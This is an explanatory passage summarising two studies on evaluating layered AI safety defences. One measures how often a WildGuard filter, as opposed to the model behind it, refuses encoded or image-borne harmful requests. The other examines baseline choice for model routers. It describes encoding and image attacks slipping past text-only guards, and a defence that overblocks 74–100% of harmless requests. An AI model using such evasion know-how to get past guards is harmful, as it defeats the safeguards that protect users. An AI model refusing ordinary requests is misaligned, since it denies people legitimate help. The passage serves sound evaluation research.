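A guarded system can refuse a request because a filter blocked it or because the model declined it. Published results usually combine the two, which can make a useless filter look effective. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them by counting how often the filter returned its fixed block message. They sent sets of 100 harmful prompts through the WildGuard filter to two open models.

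| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded request, as an attacker would send it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a real service, because no attacker supplies the plain version. But an evaluator can create it by mistake if the test software stores both versions and passes the wrong one to the guard. The researchers found released test code and a widely used benchmark that make this mistake easy, but they found no published result that the mistake had inflated.

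In another comparison, a guard that can process images and one that can't looked almost equally safe, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100. The first guard caused 99 of its 100 refusals, but all 91 of the second guard's refusals came from the model behind it. An operator who then switched to a more compliant model would lose nearly all of that protection. Cascade tests need to count the refusals that each stage causes, because the model's own refusals can hide a blind spot.

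Measuring how much harm a filter prevents requires a run without the filter. Its share of refusals isn't the same measure, since the model might have declined many of the blocked requests anyway. WildGuard lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points on encoded requests, and appeared to lower the rate by 38 to 59 points on the plain versions.

The counts should also cover matching harmless requests. The text-only guards blocked neither harmful nor harmless images, so their verdict was the same whatever the image contained. The defence with the best safety results on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of matched harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this overblocking to make a service refuse ordinary users.

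### Choosing a fair baseline

An operator comparing designs needs to choose the baseline without using the test results. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, October 2026) measures the effect of using them in studies of routers, which choose the model that answers each request. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model. If they use the test data to identify that model, the baseline benefits from information that no operator would have in advance.

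On a set of 393 harmful requests, the model chosen on training data gave more harmful answers than the one chosen with hindsight. When the researchers split the requests at random, the difference was 0.3 to 3.0 harmful answers per 100 requests, depending on how many models they compared. When the test requests came from categories absent from the training data, the difference was 4.5 to 11.3 per 100.

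The choice of comparison model can reverse a conclusion. With 44 models and unseen categories, the router's harm rate was 0.082. It looked clearly worse than the best model chosen with hindsight, which had a rate of zero, but it was better than the model an operator would actually have chosen, which had a rate of 0.113. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because the 0.113 combines the verdicts of two AI judges and fell to 0.012 when only one was used. In the smaller comparisons, the direction of the effect was the same under either judge.

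Choosing the thresholds or the rival filter on the test set can make a cascade look better or worse than it is. The baselines should also include each stage run alone. Bhatti and Vaddina found 13 cascades that caused less harm than fixed models on the same planned budget without being less useful. In 12 of them, the gain came from the cheap model, and escalation added nothing.
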